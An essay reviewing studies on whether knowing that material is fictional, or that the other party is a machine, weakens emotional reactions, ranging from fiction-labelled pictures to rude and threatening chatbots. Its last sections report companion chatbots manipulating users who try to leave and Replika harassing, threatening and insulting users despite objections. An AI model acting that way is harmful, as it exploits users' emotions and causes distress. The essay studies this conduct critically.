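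Sperduti, Arcangeli and colleagues (2016), in *The paradox of fiction*, met the same difficulty with film clips. They showed 29 volunteers 36 silent clips of about five seconds each and described half of them as coming from mock documentaries. Participants then watched the clips again without labels and rated their emotional intensity from 0 to 7. Negative clips averaged 5.48 if they had been labelled REAL and 5.02 if they had been labelled FICTION. Ratings of neutral clips hardly changed, and measured relative to them, the negative clips labelled FICTION kept 88 percent of their intensity. The label had no reliable effect on ratings of positive clips or on skin conductance. But when participants rated how fictional the negative clips were, those labelled FICTION averaged only 2.15 out of 7, so most people apparently thought they had watched real events despite the label.

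A longer and more detailed cover story still left many participants unconvinced. In *Does believing something to be fiction allow a form of moral licencing* (Thompson, Teasdale and colleagues, 2023), 123 people watched 25 minutes of a real police interview in which a Canadian air force officer confesses to murder. The experimenters told some of them that it was an improvised web series and gave them a cast list and a director's name. Of the 79 people who heard this story, 37 suspected that the footage was real. The 42 who accepted it rated the video 49.5 out of 100 on average for how upsetting it was, compared with 43.1 among those who knew it was real. This is the opposite of the expected direction, but chance could easily produce a difference of that size. The reported test statistic is too small to match these averages, but a recalculation still finds no reliable difference. The experimenters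 chose the sample size to detect a relatively strong effect, so they could easily have missed a reduction of 10 or 15 percent.

A fiction label may also weaken emotion less than a deliberate effort to remember that the material is fake. In *Automatic control of negative emotions*, Christou-Champi, Farrow and Webb (2014) told eight people to remind themselves, whenever they saw a picture of an injury, that the film industry had faked it with special effects. Nine others just pressed a key when they saw an injury. On a scale from 1 (extremely negative) to 11 (extremely positive), the first group averaged 6.4 in the first training session and the second group 4.0. At the start of the experiment, people had rated their mood at 7.7 after pictures of uninjured body parts. If 7.7 is treated as neutral, the group that used the reminder had about a third as much negative feeling as the other group.

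This is a much larger reduction than any of the labels produced, but it comes from very small groups, and the instructions made the desired answer obvious. The experimenters asked people to change how they felt, had them press a key when the feeling subsided, and then asked how they felt, so some of the reported improvement may have been politeness. Still, spending up to ten seconds telling oneself that a wound is fake probably does weaken emotion more than reading the word SIMULATION before a picture, and a chatbot's disclaimer is more like reading that word.

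### Smiles, angry faces and the word "fake"

*Deepfake smiles matter less* (Eiserbeck, Maier and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of labeling faces as AI-generated. The experimenters told 30 participants that computers could now generate portraits often indistinguishable from photographs, and showed them a video about the technique. Participants then saw smiling, neutral and angry faces, each after the word REAL or FAKE, though every face was a photograph of an existing person. They rated how negative or positive each expression was from 1 to 101.

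Smiles labeled REAL had an average rating of 75.0 on a hundred-point scale, and those labeled FAKE averaged 73.1. Participants also took about 77 milliseconds longer to rate the smiles labeled FAKE. The label had no reliable effect on ratings of angry faces. With the FAKE label, smiles retained about 95 percent of their effect and angry faces about 99 percent. The study's title is accurate in that smiles mattered less, but the difference was under two points.

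The brain recordings showed a similar pattern, but with weaker evidence. Three early signals differed between smiling and neutral faces when the label was REAL, but not reliably when it was FAKE. Two of those signals and the late positive potential differed between angry and neutral faces under both labels. However, a reliable effect under only one label does not prove that the two effects differ. Eiserbeck and colleagues acknowledge that the direct test of that difference was not significant for any of the brain signals.

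They suggest that people stay on guard against anger whether or not its source is real, and that flagging negative images as fake may therefore offer little protection. That would matter for simulated threats, but the experiment does not establish it. Participants rated the expression on the face, not their own fear, and a calm viewer can still recognize a scowl. The late positive potential doesn't show whether they were afraid either, because it reflects attention and not fear in particular. The angry faces were also small cropped photographs shown for 0.8 seconds, and the people in them were not angry with the viewer.

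Smiles may also have been more vulnerable to the label because a smile can be insincere, and the word FAKE may have made participants think of false smiles as well as computer-generated people. Fewer people would think of a scowl as polite pretence. If so, the results partly reflect what the word "fake" suggests about a smile, and a label such as "AI-generated" might have had a different effect.

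### Rejection in an interview and in a game

The best evidence that a fiction label doesn't generally weaken emotion comes from people who took part in a conversation. *The Paradox of Fiction Revisited* (Seppänen, Toivanen and colleagues, 2021) compared how 39 students in Helsinki, nearly all of them training as teachers, reacted to mild rejection in an interview and in theatre improvisation. The emotion was closer to hurt or annoyance than to fear. After an earlier improvisation course, one student had written that they knew their partners were supposed to be rude but still felt "slightly annoyed and taken aback".

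The interview lasted ten minutes and was supposedly about university life. The interviewer was an actor who had learned to belittle answers with a "yes, but", to interrupt, and to look bored or avoid eye contact. About half the students knew in advance that the interviewer would be impolite. Afterwards, a researcher led each student through improvisation exercises with the same three kinds of rejection, and announced each kind before it began. Electrodes recorded the students' reactions in the five seconds after each rejection.

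Averaged over the three kinds, the interview and the game did not differ reliably in the activity of the frowning and smiling muscles, or in the asymmetry between the left and right front of the brain, which researchers use as a sign of the urge to withdraw. Skin conductance responses, the brief rises that follow an event, were higher in the game, while heart rate was lower. Students whose hearts reacted strongly in one setting also tended to react strongly in the other (a correlation of 0.84), although that could just mean that some people have more reactive hearts.

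Unlike people viewing pictures, the students had to speak in both settings. An interruption forces a person to stop talking and start listening, and the body responds to that change whether the conversation is real or improvised. This may be why heart rate and frowning were so similar during real and improvised interruptions.

After belittling remarks, students' hearts slowed more sharply in the game, where they knew exactly which rejection was coming, than in the interview, where the rejections were unexpected. Seppänen and colleagues had predicted the opposite, since knowing what was coming should have made the game easier. They suggest that the interviewer's slower way of speaking may have delayed the response. Students who knew that the interviewer would be rude reacted no differently from those who did not, though with about 20 people in each group, only a large difference would have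 shown up.

The demands of the task most likely explain the higher skin conductance, because the students were improvising for the first time and mental effort also makes people sweat. However, this explanation is weakened by the fact that skin conductance responses were higher in the game only for interruptions. They were lower for belittling remarks, as one would expect if fiction softens rejection. An average over the three kinds of rejection hides this difference and doesn't show that fictional rejection is more upsetting than real rejection.

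The comparison has other weaknesses. The game always came second, so the students may have been tired or more relaxed by then. An actor performed the "real" rejection, and some students may have guessed this. A different person rejected them in the game, often with an enthusiasm that could have made them smile. The share of the reaction that remained in the game cannot be calculated without friendly versions of both the interview and the game. Finding no difference among fewer than 40 people also does not prove that the reactions were equal. The experiment does show that people had measurable bodily reactions to being belittled or ignored even when they knew it was a game and knew exactly what was coming.

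### Personal relevance

Seppänen and colleagues suggest that self-relevance kept the reactions strong. In the game, the partner rejected ideas that the students had just made up, so the students had something real at stake. The experiment did not vary self-relevance, so this is a guess, but two of the picture and film studies measured self-relevance.

In the study by Makowski and colleagues, people reported more intense emotion when the subject of an unpleasant picture mattered to them. Reminders of their own past had a much weaker effect. Neither relationship changed noticeably when people believed the picture was simulated. The fiction label seems to have reduced emotion by about the same amount whether or not the subject mattered to them, so more relevant pictures still produced stronger emotion. Skin conductance, by contrast, rose with the importance of the subject only under the REAL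 label, but the evidence for this fell short of the study's own threshold.

Sperduti and colleagues state in their summary that personal memories counteracted the fiction label for negative film clips, but their detailed analysis does not support this. Positive and neutral clips were more intense when they brought back memories, but the link was not reliable for negative clips, and memories did not alter the label's effect for any type of clip. They also describe an experiment by Goldstein (2009), in which people found film scenes sadder if they had lived through something similar, whether the experimenters had called the story true or invented. The scenes came from popular films such as *Kramer vs. Kramer*, so neither label was very convincing.

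This suggests that a disclaimer would help someone like Charles, whose imaginary blackmailer knows about his loan, but that he would start out more distressed than a reader with no secrets. The evidence is indirect. Participants judged for themselves how relevant each picture was, and people who feel strongly about a picture may decide afterwards that its subject matters to them. An experimenter would have to randomly assign personal and impersonal versions to find out whether the relevance or the feeling comes first. The pictures were also relevant only in a fairly weak sense, since a photograph of a car crash may remind people of their own accident but does not name them.

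### From a picture to a message addressed to the reader

The results differ partly because the experimenters meant different things by "unreal". In the film-set story, the wounds were make-up. The portraits labelled fake supposedly showed people who did not exist. In the improvisation, the partner was a real person who did not mean to be rude. Learning that a man's wound is make-up gives a viewer good reason to feel less pity, but it is less clear why a face should look less angry because a computer drew it. The results also depended on whether people believed the label, what they had to do, and whether the experimenters asked about their own feelings or about a face.

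The figure of 86 to 90 percent may therefore be too high or too low for simulated threats. Viewers of the pictures were never in danger, even when the label was REAL, because the label only told them whether something had really happened to somebody else. A threatening message concerns the reader's own safety, so being sure that it is simulated might reduce fear much more than a fiction label reduces the unpleasantness of a picture. Someone who receives an insult must go on reading or answer, which is more like the improvisation than like looking at a photograph. I expect a label to weaken hurt and annoyance less than fear, but none of these experiments compared the three.

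Guilt may depend more on reality than some other emotions do. In a study by LaMarre and Landreville (2009), cited by Sperduti and colleagues, people felt guiltier after a documentary about the Rwandan genocide than after a feature film about it, but no more or less disgusted. The comparison is weak because the films differed in many ways besides being fact or fiction. Still, it suggests that an overall rating of "negative emotion" could miss a large drop in one feeling when another drops only slightly.

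To calculate what share of the emotional response to a chatbot's threat remains when readers know it is simulated, an experimenter would have to show a threatening message and a neutral one, each to some readers who thought it was real and some who thought it was simulated. Readers would rate fear, hurt and guilt separately, and say whether they believed what they had been told. This would be hard to do ethically, because some people would have to believe for a while that the threat against them was real.

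## How people react to a party they know is a machine

Researchers can avoid part of this ethical problem by telling participants that the other party is a program. Psychologists have done this with computer players that exclude people from a game, with virtual people who appear to suffer or to judge participants and, in one small study, with a rude chatbot. These experiments measured hurt, distress on behalf of someone else, stress and anger. None of them threatened the participants, so they provide only indirect evidence about fear. They are more useful for testing whether being ignored, judged or insulted can upset people who don't believe the other party has a mind.

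### Exclusion by a computer

Cyberball is a computer game that psychologists have used since 2000 to study ostracism, which means ignoring and excluding someone. The participant controls one of several figures that throw a ball to each other on a screen. People at other computers supposedly control the other figures, but a program controls them all. In one version, everyone gets an equal share of the throws. In the other, the participant receives the ball a couple of times at the start and then never again, without any unkind words or explanation.

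*The Ordinal Effects of Ostracism* (Hartgerink, van Beest and colleagues, 2015) combined 120 Cyberball studies with 11,869 participants. Many of the studies used a questionnaire about four needs: belonging, self-esteem, control, and the sense that one's existence is meaningful. On the first measure after the game, excluded players scored 1.36 standard deviations worse than included players. This is a very large effect for psychology, with the average excluded player doing worse than about nine in ten included players. On the last measure, taken on average about five minutes after the game, the gap was 0.73 standard deviations. The first and last measures could be of different things, so the two figures don't show how quickly a single feeling fades.

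Zadro and colleagues (2004), in *How low can you go?*, tried to find a form of exclusion too trivial to hurt. In their first study, they told some participants that they were playing against a computer and others that they were playing against people. In the second, they also told some participants that the other players, whether human or computer, were following instructions about whom to throw to. Exclusion lowered scores on the four needs by a similar amount across these conditions, even when participants believed they were playing against a scripted computer and so had nobody to blame. According to the summary in *Mobile Health Interventions*, exclusion also made them angry.

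Hartgerink and colleagues report that exclusion made scores on the first measure 1.63 standard deviations worse in the first study, which had 62 participants, and 1.75 worse in the second, which had 77. By their usual rule, these figures come from the condition that the experimenters treated as standard, presumably the one with human opponents. Changing what participants believed about their opponents altered the effect by only 0.11 standard deviations in the first study and 0.29 in the second.

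These differences are small, but the samples were too small to measure them precisely. The first study had about 15 people in each of four groups, so the true difference could plausibly have been a full standard deviation in either direction, and a reduction of that size would have removed more than half of the hurt. (The meta-analysis labels its uncertainty figures as standard errors, but for samples of this size they can only be squared standard errors, so the estimates are less precise than they look.) Zadro's experiments are good evidence that exclusion by a known computer can hurt, but much weaker evidence that it hurts as much as exclusion by people.

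The belief may also matter more once people have had time to think. Kipling Williams, one of the inventors of Cyberball, argues that the hurt begins as a reflex and that people consider who excluded them only afterwards. In Zadro's two studies, the differences between opponents were larger on the last measure, at 1.12 and 0.70, though only the first is more than chance would easily produce, and only barely. The wider evidence doesn't favour Williams, because in studies that varied a second factor alongside exclusion, that factor changed the effect by an average of 0.46 at the first measure and about 0.20 at the last.

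The questionnaire's control scores are also hard to interpret. A player who never gets the ball has less control over the game, whoever is throwing it, so a low score may partly describe the game accurately. This problem affects mood ratings less.

Weschke and Niedeggen (2013) measured mood in *The Effect of the Physical Presence of Co-Players on Perceived Ostracism*. They told 15 people that they were playing over the internet and another 15 that they were playing with two people in the same room. Those two people wore electrodes and were working with the experimenters. After a round in which they rarely got the ball, participants rated their agreement with the statement that the other players were computer-generated. The internet group averaged 4.1 out of 5, so most of them did not believe the story, while the same-room group averaged 2.4. On a scale of negative mood from 4 to 20, exclusion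 raised the internet group's average from 8.5 to 12.6 and the same-room group's from 8.5 to 11.1. The difference between the groups was not reliable, but there was no sign that suspecting a computer had protected anyone.

An early brain signal after each catch did differ between the groups during exclusion, so the questionnaire may have failed to detect a difference. Participants may also have become suspicious only after they felt hurt. Both groups were more inclined to think they were playing against a computer in the round that excluded them, and deciding that nobody was there may help people feel better, much as some viewers seem to decide that a horrible picture must be staged.

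### Giving shocks to a virtual woman

In the 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram asked people at Yale to give a stranger increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers in a memory test. The participants did not know that the shocks were fake and the stranger was an accomplice. In one version, 65 percent continued to the maximum of 450 volts despite the stranger's screams. Most were visibly distressed. Because of this distress and the deception, researchers can no longer repeat the experiment in its original form.

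In *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006) repeated Milgram's procedure with a computer-generated woman as the victim. All 34 participants knew she was artificial. They wore 3D glasses and sat in a small room with images projected on three walls and the floor, a shock machine on the desk and a real experimenter beside them. The aim was to study presence, the tendency to respond to a virtual situation as if it were happening.

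Twenty-three participants saw and heard the woman throughout. An actor had recorded her lines, which included cries of pain, complaints that she had "never agreed to this" and a demand to stop the experiment. Towards the end, her head slumped forward and she stopped responding. The other 11 saw her for only a few seconds at the start. After that, her answers appeared as text, and she did not protest.

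Six of the 23 stopped before the last shock, and none of the 11 did. In interviews afterwards, 12 of the 23 said they had wanted to stop, compared with 1 of the 11. All of them said this was because of their negative feelings about what was happening. Five of the 12 knew Milgram's work well and may have been thinking of its moral. Slater and colleagues found no reliable sign that this knowledge made a difference, but with so few people they could easily have missed an effect.

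They also recorded heart rate. The averages below are in beats per minute.

| | At rest | Start of the memory test | End of the memory test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw and heard the woman (23 people) | 70.2 | 74.4 | 78.0 |
| Read her answers as text (11 people) | 77.7 | 82.0 | 78.7 |

Heart rate rose in both groups when the test began. Among those who could see the woman, it kept rising, to almost eight beats per minute above the resting level. In the text group, it fell back to within one beat per minute of where it had started. The two groups finished at nearly the same rate, so the evidence is the difference in how much their rates changed, and it would be more convincing if both groups had started at the same rate.

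Arousal, measured by skin conductance, was higher in the group that saw the woman, but only around the later shocks, when she was protesting. Both groups pressed the same button and heard the same buzz, so neither can explain the difference.

Participants also behaved as if the woman might be in trouble. Under the rules, they had to treat silence as a wrong answer and give a shock. When she did not answer question 28, those who could see her staring at them waited a median of 23 seconds before declaring the answer incorrect, and one waited 78 seconds. The median in the text group was 7 seconds. Eight people read the question again, and one called "Hello? Hello?" and told the experimenter with apparent concern that the woman wasn't answering.

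The experiment cannot show whether text moves people less than a face and a voice, because the text condition also removed the protests. Nothing those 11 people read suggested that anyone was in pain. Slater and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what would have happened if the woman had protested in writing. That untested condition is the most like a chatbot, whose pleas and threats are usually text.

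The participants were distressed for the virtual woman, and perhaps felt guilty because they were pressing the button. Nobody was afraid that she would harm them. The study had no comparison group with a real victim, so we can't calculate how much of the normal reaction remained. Slater and colleagues thought the responses resembled those in Milgram's studies at a lower intensity, but their virtual woman also complained less violently than Milgram's accomplice. One participant said he wasn't too upset because she didn't scream at or insult him.

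Slater and colleagues explain the results by proposing that participants knew explicitly that nobody was suffering, but the sights and sounds gave them implicit knowledge that their actions were hurting somebody. Because this implicit "knowledge" was false, Gendler's term "alief" seems to describe it better. The interviews suggest that more than one process was at work. Some people felt bad directly, while others felt bad because they wondered "what if it were real?", which is closer to the thought theory. Others said they could continue only by constantly reassuring themselves that nothing was really happening.

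Gonzalez-Franco, Slater and colleagues (2018), in *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication*, looked more closely at attempts to help. Forty male students gave shocks to a virtual young man wearing their university's sweatshirt. For each question, they read out a list of words with the correct answer in capitals. Another 20 men read the same lists with no virtual person there. The students stressed the correct answer more than these men did, which suggests that they were trying to give the virtual man a hint. Six of the 40 students asked to quit.

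The students who identified more strongly with science gave more help and hesitated longer before the shocks, but they reported less stress. This makes the waiting times in the earlier study harder to interpret, because a long pause may come from distress or from a calm person's belief that a responsible researcher would wait.

### Speaking to a virtual committee

Stress tests with virtual audiences put the participant under pressure, unlike experiments in which virtual victims protested about how participants treated them. Most of these tests are versions of the Trier Social Stress Test, which *Virtual Reality for Research in Social Neuroscience* describes as a five-minute speech followed by five minutes of mental arithmetic, in front of two or three people who keep their faces neutral. In the virtual version, computer-generated figures replace these people.

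Many of these experiments measure cortisol, a hormone the body releases in the minutes after something stressful. Like skin conductance, it doesn't identify a particular emotion. One early virtual version raised cortisol and heart rate more than a neutral condition did, and *Stress reactivity to an electronic version of the Trier Social Stress Test* describes the increases as comparable to those in previous studies with a live committee. Comparing separate experiments this way is less reliable than randomly assigning people to a live or a virtual committee.

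A 2026 experiment, *Aurally impressed, yet not more stressed*, found a smaller effect. Cortisol rose by 0.41 standard deviations in the group that took the full test and fell in a group with an easier task that included reading aloud to the committee. About 41 percent of participants had a clear cortisol response, compared with 33 to 86 percent in earlier live and virtual tests. The paper also cites a meta-analysis of virtual stress tests in which cortisol and similar measures rose by 0.65 on average, with results from 0.21 to 1.65. Unlike cortisol, reported stress also increased in the group with the easier task, by up to 30 percent.

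More elaborate simulations do not necessarily produce more stress. In the 2026 experiment, more realistic sound impressed participants but did not make them more stressed. *A systematic scoping review identifying effective virtual reality stress tasks* (2026) describes another experiment, in which an audience of 3 virtual people raised heart rate more than an audience of 6 or 15. The woman in the virtual Milgram study was crudely simulated by current standards, and nobody could have mistaken her for a real person. In a pilot with three participants, she showed no discomfort, but one participant thought he saw some and felt uneasy about continuing.

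These tests show that people can have a strong bodily reaction to speaking in front of a committee they know is virtual. It is less clear that the committee causes the reaction. The speech and the arithmetic are real tasks that people can do badly, and a researcher usually sees the result. Someone who stumbles over a subtraction may be embarrassed by the mistake itself or because the researcher saw it. A person who receives a chatbot's insults alone at home has no researcher watching, though she may worry about who can read the transcript.

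### Unfair offers and polite reviews

Other experiments have found that people react much less to a machine, or not at all. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other player rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. Anyone interested only in money would accept any offer, but *An evaluation of the Ultimatum Game as a measure of irritability* notes that people often reject offers of less than 40 percent of the total. They do so considerably less often when they believe a computer made the offer.

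That difference doesn't prove that they are less angry with the computer. Rejecting a person's offer punishes someone who was greedy, but rejecting a computer's offer costs the player money without punishing anyone, so an equally angry player might accept it.

For this reason, the bodily measurements in van 't Wout and colleagues (2006), *Affective state and decision-making in the Ultimatum Game*, are more informative. Thirty students played the game while electrodes recorded their skin conductance. It was higher for unfair offers than for fair ones, and was associated with rejecting them, but only when the offers came from people. The students may have been torn over what to do rather than angry, and a study of 30 people could have missed a weak response to the computer. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that a known machine always produces the same reaction as a person.

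The two games are unpleasant for different reasons. A low offer costs the player a little money, but it offends mostly because of what it implies about the other player's attitude. A computer has no attitude, so the player has little to resent. Someone left out in Cyberball spends several minutes watching a game she can't join, even when the other players are software. If this explanation is right, knowing that the other party is a machine should weaken emotions that depend on blame more than those that depend on what happened. The explanation is only partial, because people in Zadro's experiments were angry as well as hurt.

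Those who expect strong reactions to chatbots often cite the "computers are social actors" (CASA) theory, which Clifford Nass and his colleagues developed in the 1990s. The theory holds that people automatically apply social rules to computers, even though they know computers have no feelings. In the best-known experiment, people who had worked with a computer rated its performance more politely when the same computer asked for their opinion. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) reports a direct replication of that experiment, which found no such politeness.

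Heyselaar suggests that people treat a technology socially only while it is new. If so, reactions to chatbots should weaken as people get used to them, and experiments from 2004 on computer opponents need repeating. But a single failed replication could mean either that the effect has faded or that it was never reliable. To test the explanation, researchers would have to compare people with different amounts of experience with the technology, or follow the same users over time.

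Researchers also disagree about whether the finding applies to chatbots. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) argues that people will probably still treat chatbots socially, because they are newer than desktop computers and give more social cues. This is plausible, since an insult that responds to the user's last sentence is very unlike a desktop computer's request for feedback. But *One size fits all?* (2026) found that participants were less considerate towards robots than people are towards each other, and it cites other games in which people cooperate less with robots. All of this work is about manners and cooperation, and a person can be curt with a machine but still feel hurt by what it produces.

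*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that a label can change feelings. People felt closer to their conversation partner when the messages were AI-generated than when a human wrote them, but only if the experimenters had labelled the AI as human. A label may not affect closeness and hostility equally, as the results with supposedly fake smiles and scowls suggested.

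### A rude chatbot and a rude "human"

Very few experiments have compared rudeness from a chatbot with rudeness from a person. *Does it matter who is rude?* (Ludlage, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, is one of them. Ludlage asked 104 people to chat online for four minutes. She told some that they would be talking to a chatbot and the rest that they would be talking to another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies. Half the conversations were friendly chats about everyday topics. In the others, the model dismissed or challenged what people said. The general template for its instructions ruled out slurs and threats.

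Participants then rated twelve emotions from 1 to 5. The table shows their average ratings for the negative emotions. The share retained is calculated as in the previous section, except that here it compares a known chatbot with a supposed human.

| Emotion | Chatbot, polite | Chatbot, rude | "Human", polite | "Human", rude | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 1.49 | 2.64 | 1.58 | 3.65 | 56% |
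| Irritable | 2.14 | 3.44 | 2.08 | 4.15 | 63% |
| Upset | 1.66 | 3.00 | 1.54 | 3.40 | 72% |
| Distressed | 2.03 | 2.64 | 2.37 | 3.10 | 84% |
| Nervous | 1.63 | 2.20 | 1.71 | 2.70 | 58% |
| Guilty | 1.57 | 2.00 | 1.46 | 2.20 | 58% |

People who knew they were talking to a chatbot were clearly more irritated and upset when it was rude. Ludlage concludes that people's emotions did not depend on whether they thought they were talking to a person or a chatbot. Her tests found no reliable overall difference, but the groups had only 20 to 35 people each, and in every row of the table rudeness had a smaller effect when it came from a known chatbot. For the six negative emotions together, the effect was about 64 percent as large as when people thought they were talking to a person. A reduction of about a third would matter a good deal, but this experiment was too small to confirm it or rule it out.

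Anger was the only negative emotion for which the difference was statistically reliable. This is as expected if anger depends on blame, and it agrees with the Ultimatum Game. However, the size of the difference is very uncertain, plausibly anywhere from almost nothing to 1.8 points on the five-point scale. Ludlage also tested twelve emotions separately, which makes it more likely that one would show a reliable difference by chance. The only other emotion to show one was pride, which was higher after a rude "human" than after a polite one, while the reverse was true with the chatbot, for no obvious reason.

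The "human" conversations also had a built-in delay to imitate a person typing, while the chatbot conversations did not. The delay itself could have irritated people, or it could have reduced the number of rude replies that fit into four minutes. Some people in the "human" groups noticed that they were talking to an AI. As with the disbelieved picture labels, this would make the reported difference smaller than the real effect of believing that the other party is human.

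The written comments may be more useful than the averages. Several people who knew they were talking to a chatbot found its rudeness funny or "sassy", while others found it mean and were annoyed or even sad. Among those who thought they were talking to a person, irritation was the main reaction, and some said their adrenaline had risen. Irritability ratings also varied about twice as much among people who received rudeness from a known chatbot as among those who thought it came from a person. Knowing that the speaker was a machine may have let some people treat the abuse as entertainment but helped the others little.

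## What happens when chatbots threaten, harass or pressure people

The chatbot in Ludlage's experiment was rude, but its instructions ruled out threats. The closest controlled evidence on threats comes from marketing research on companion chatbots, which are designed for an ongoing friendly or romantic relationship. Most companies that make them earn more when people keep chatting. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) therefore looked at what the chatbots send when a user says goodbye and what the user does next.

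### Saying goodbye to a companion chatbot

Some people say goodbye to chatbots instead of closing the window. In three sets of real conversations, De Freitas and colleagues found that 12 to 23 percent included a farewell, and that longer conversations were more likely to include one.

They then tested six popular apps 200 times each. GPT-4o, a language model, wrote the user's side of a short chat and ended it with a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers read the apps' replies and marked the manipulative ones. Manipulation influences people by exploiting their emotions or weaknesses, or by deceiving them, instead of by giving good reasons. In five of the apps, 374 of the 1,000 replies were manipulative, with rates ranging from 14 percent on Chai to 59 percent on PolyBuzz. The sixth, Flourish, which focuses on mental health, produced none.

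The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. About 50 of the 1,000 replies used what the researchers call "physical or coercive restraint", language implying that the user can't leave without the chatbot's permission. No human users took part in the audit, so it doesn't show how people feel about these replies. On three of the apps, the researchers also chatted with randomly chosen popular characters. The characters' creators may have wanted some of them to act like jealous lovers who won't let go, so the audit can't fully separate a company's tactics from role-play.

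The experimenters told the 1,161 participants in the main experiment that they would be talking to an AI companion. Each participant chatted for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a chatbot that ran on GPT-4, and then had to send a farewell. Jessie's reply depended on which of six groups the participant was in. The control group received a polite goodbye. The restraint group received the role-play line "Grabs you by the arm before you can leave", followed by "No, you're not going."

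This comes very close to a simulated threat in the strict sense, because participants knew that Jessie was an AI and a chatbot can't physically grab anyone's arm. The only thing missing is evidence of whether they thought Jessie had intentions, because nobody asked them.

After the reply, participants could leave by pressing a button or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. The table shows their average behavior.

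| Jessie's reply to the farewell | Extra seconds | Extra messages | Extra words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite goodbye (control) | 16 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Plea not to leave ("I need you!") | 42 | 0.9 | 9.9 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 | 10.5 |
| Complaint about not getting an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 13.8 |
| Restraint (grabbing the arm) | 63 | 1.6 | 16.1 |
| Hint of one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 17.4 |

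People in the restraint group stayed about four times as long as the control group, but still only about a minute on average. Their times varied widely, with a standard deviation about twice the average, which suggests that a few people who stayed for several minutes raised the average and most left sooner.

People who stayed longer after a threat were not necessarily frightened into staying. The researchers read 250 of the continued conversations, 50 for each manipulative reply, and found that participants repeated that they were leaving in three quarters of them. In the restraint group, about a third reacted negatively, with replies such as "weirdo..." or "Are you threatening me?" About 44 percent were polite, and one person offered to come back "after 8:00 pm EST". Across all five groups, fewer than 4 percent responded with humour, which is surprising given how many of Ludlage's participants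 found a rude chatbot funny.

One weakness of the comparison with the control group is that a polite goodbye closes a conversation, while the manipulative replies all invite an answer. A friendly question about the user's plans for the evening would probably have produced some extra messages too, but the experiment had no group that received one.

After the chat, participants rated the anger, guilt, curiosity and enjoyment they had felt on reading Jessie's reply. The experimenters did not ask about fear, the most obvious response to a threat. They used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the difference in behaviour went along with differences in feeling. Anger accounted for some of the extra messages and words after every manipulative reply, but not for the extra time, which fits people typing a sharp answer and leaving. Guilt and enjoyment did not account for any of the differences.

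The method cannot prove that anger made people type, because they gave their ratings at the end and arguing with Jessie may have made them angrier. Guilt did not explain why they went on writing, but they may still have felt guilty. De Freitas and colleagues had expected little guilt after a single short chat with a stranger. Their main article does not give the average anger in each group, so we cannot tell whether being grabbed by the arm annoyed people more than Ludlage's rude replies did.

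This might change if people had known the chatbot for longer. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, chatting for 15 minutes instead of 5 made no difference, but the only tactic tested was the chatbot hinting that it had one more thing to say. Ten more minutes of small talk is also a poor approximation of the months that some users spend with a companion.

In the last experiment, 1,137 people imagined using a companion app and read a farewell with one of the six replies. Those who read the restraint reply averaged 74 out of 100 on intention to stop using the app and 67 on intention to criticise it to others, compared with 46 and 35 for those who read a neutral reply. The reply hinting at one more thing to say, which had kept people chatting longest, did no worse than the neutral reply on either scale. These participants had no relationship with the app and were judging a single line,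 so their answers are a better measure of disapproval than of hurt.

Some participants from the main experiment also discussed Jessie with each other on Reddit, an online discussion site. Several called the farewell "clingy" or "possessive". One wrote that it reminded him of one ex-girlfriend who had threatened to kill herself if he left, and another who had hit him in the face. Jessie's replies contained nothing about his life. He made the connection himself, much as the counterpart theory of fiction would predict, and any distress he felt was about real people. People who post such comments are presumably those the message affected most, so we can't tell from the thread how common his reaction was.

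### Sexual and violent messages from Replika

Replika, one of the apps in the audit, is a companion chatbot with more than 10 million registered users. Two research teams have collected cases in which it harassed users, insulted them or role-played violence against them.

Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced sexual harassment*, started from 154,315 Google Play reviews written between 2017 and 2023. They excluded very short reviews and those longer than 68 tokens (roughly, words), and kept the 35,105 that software classified as negative. A language model picked out 1,040 that seemed to be complaints of sexual harassment, and human readers kept 800 of these. In 177 of the 800, reviewers complained that the sexual behaviour had continued despite objections, and in 85, that a safety measure had failed. One user had chosen the "brother" setting to prevent flirting, but the chatbot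 flirted anyway.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, used posts and screenshots from a Reddit forum for Replika users. Software extracted 35,390 conversation excerpts from 10,149 people. Two researchers read 2,000 of the excerpts to develop 13 categories of harmful behaviour, and GPT-4o sorted the rest. Around a third of the roughly 10,300 harmful cases in the final collection were classed as harassment and violence, including 1,678 cases of sexual misconduct and 825 of physical aggression. Another 658 were verbal abuse, such as "You're a failure."

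The app store reviewers mostly described discomfort, disgust and disappointment, and fewer described fear. One reported panic attacks and sleepless nights after Replika wrote that it was going to chase them. Another, who had installed the app because of anxiety, said it had traumatised them and that they were crying as they wrote. The researchers reworded all the reviews so that nobody could trace them. Among the 21 reviewers who said they were minors, disgust was common and fear was rarer.

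It is often unclear what these people believed. Some thought that Replika's employees were typing the messages. Others had received messages saying they were being watched through their phone's camera, and worried that it was true. A person in either position is not facing a simulated threat, since phones do have cameras and software can record. The review by the person who lost sleep over being chased doesn't make clear whether they believed in a human stalker or knew that a program can't chase anyone, which makes a large difference to what the case can show.

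Disgust is less of a problem in this respect. Someone who wants a friend to talk to and receives a blurred nude with a subscription offer has been insulted or cheated, whether or not a person sent it. Many of these reviewers called Replika an AI and directed their anger at the company. Knowing that a chatbot has no mind doesn't calm anger at the people who sell it, because those people do have intentions. Some reviewers compared the chatbot to a prostitute and the developers to predators.

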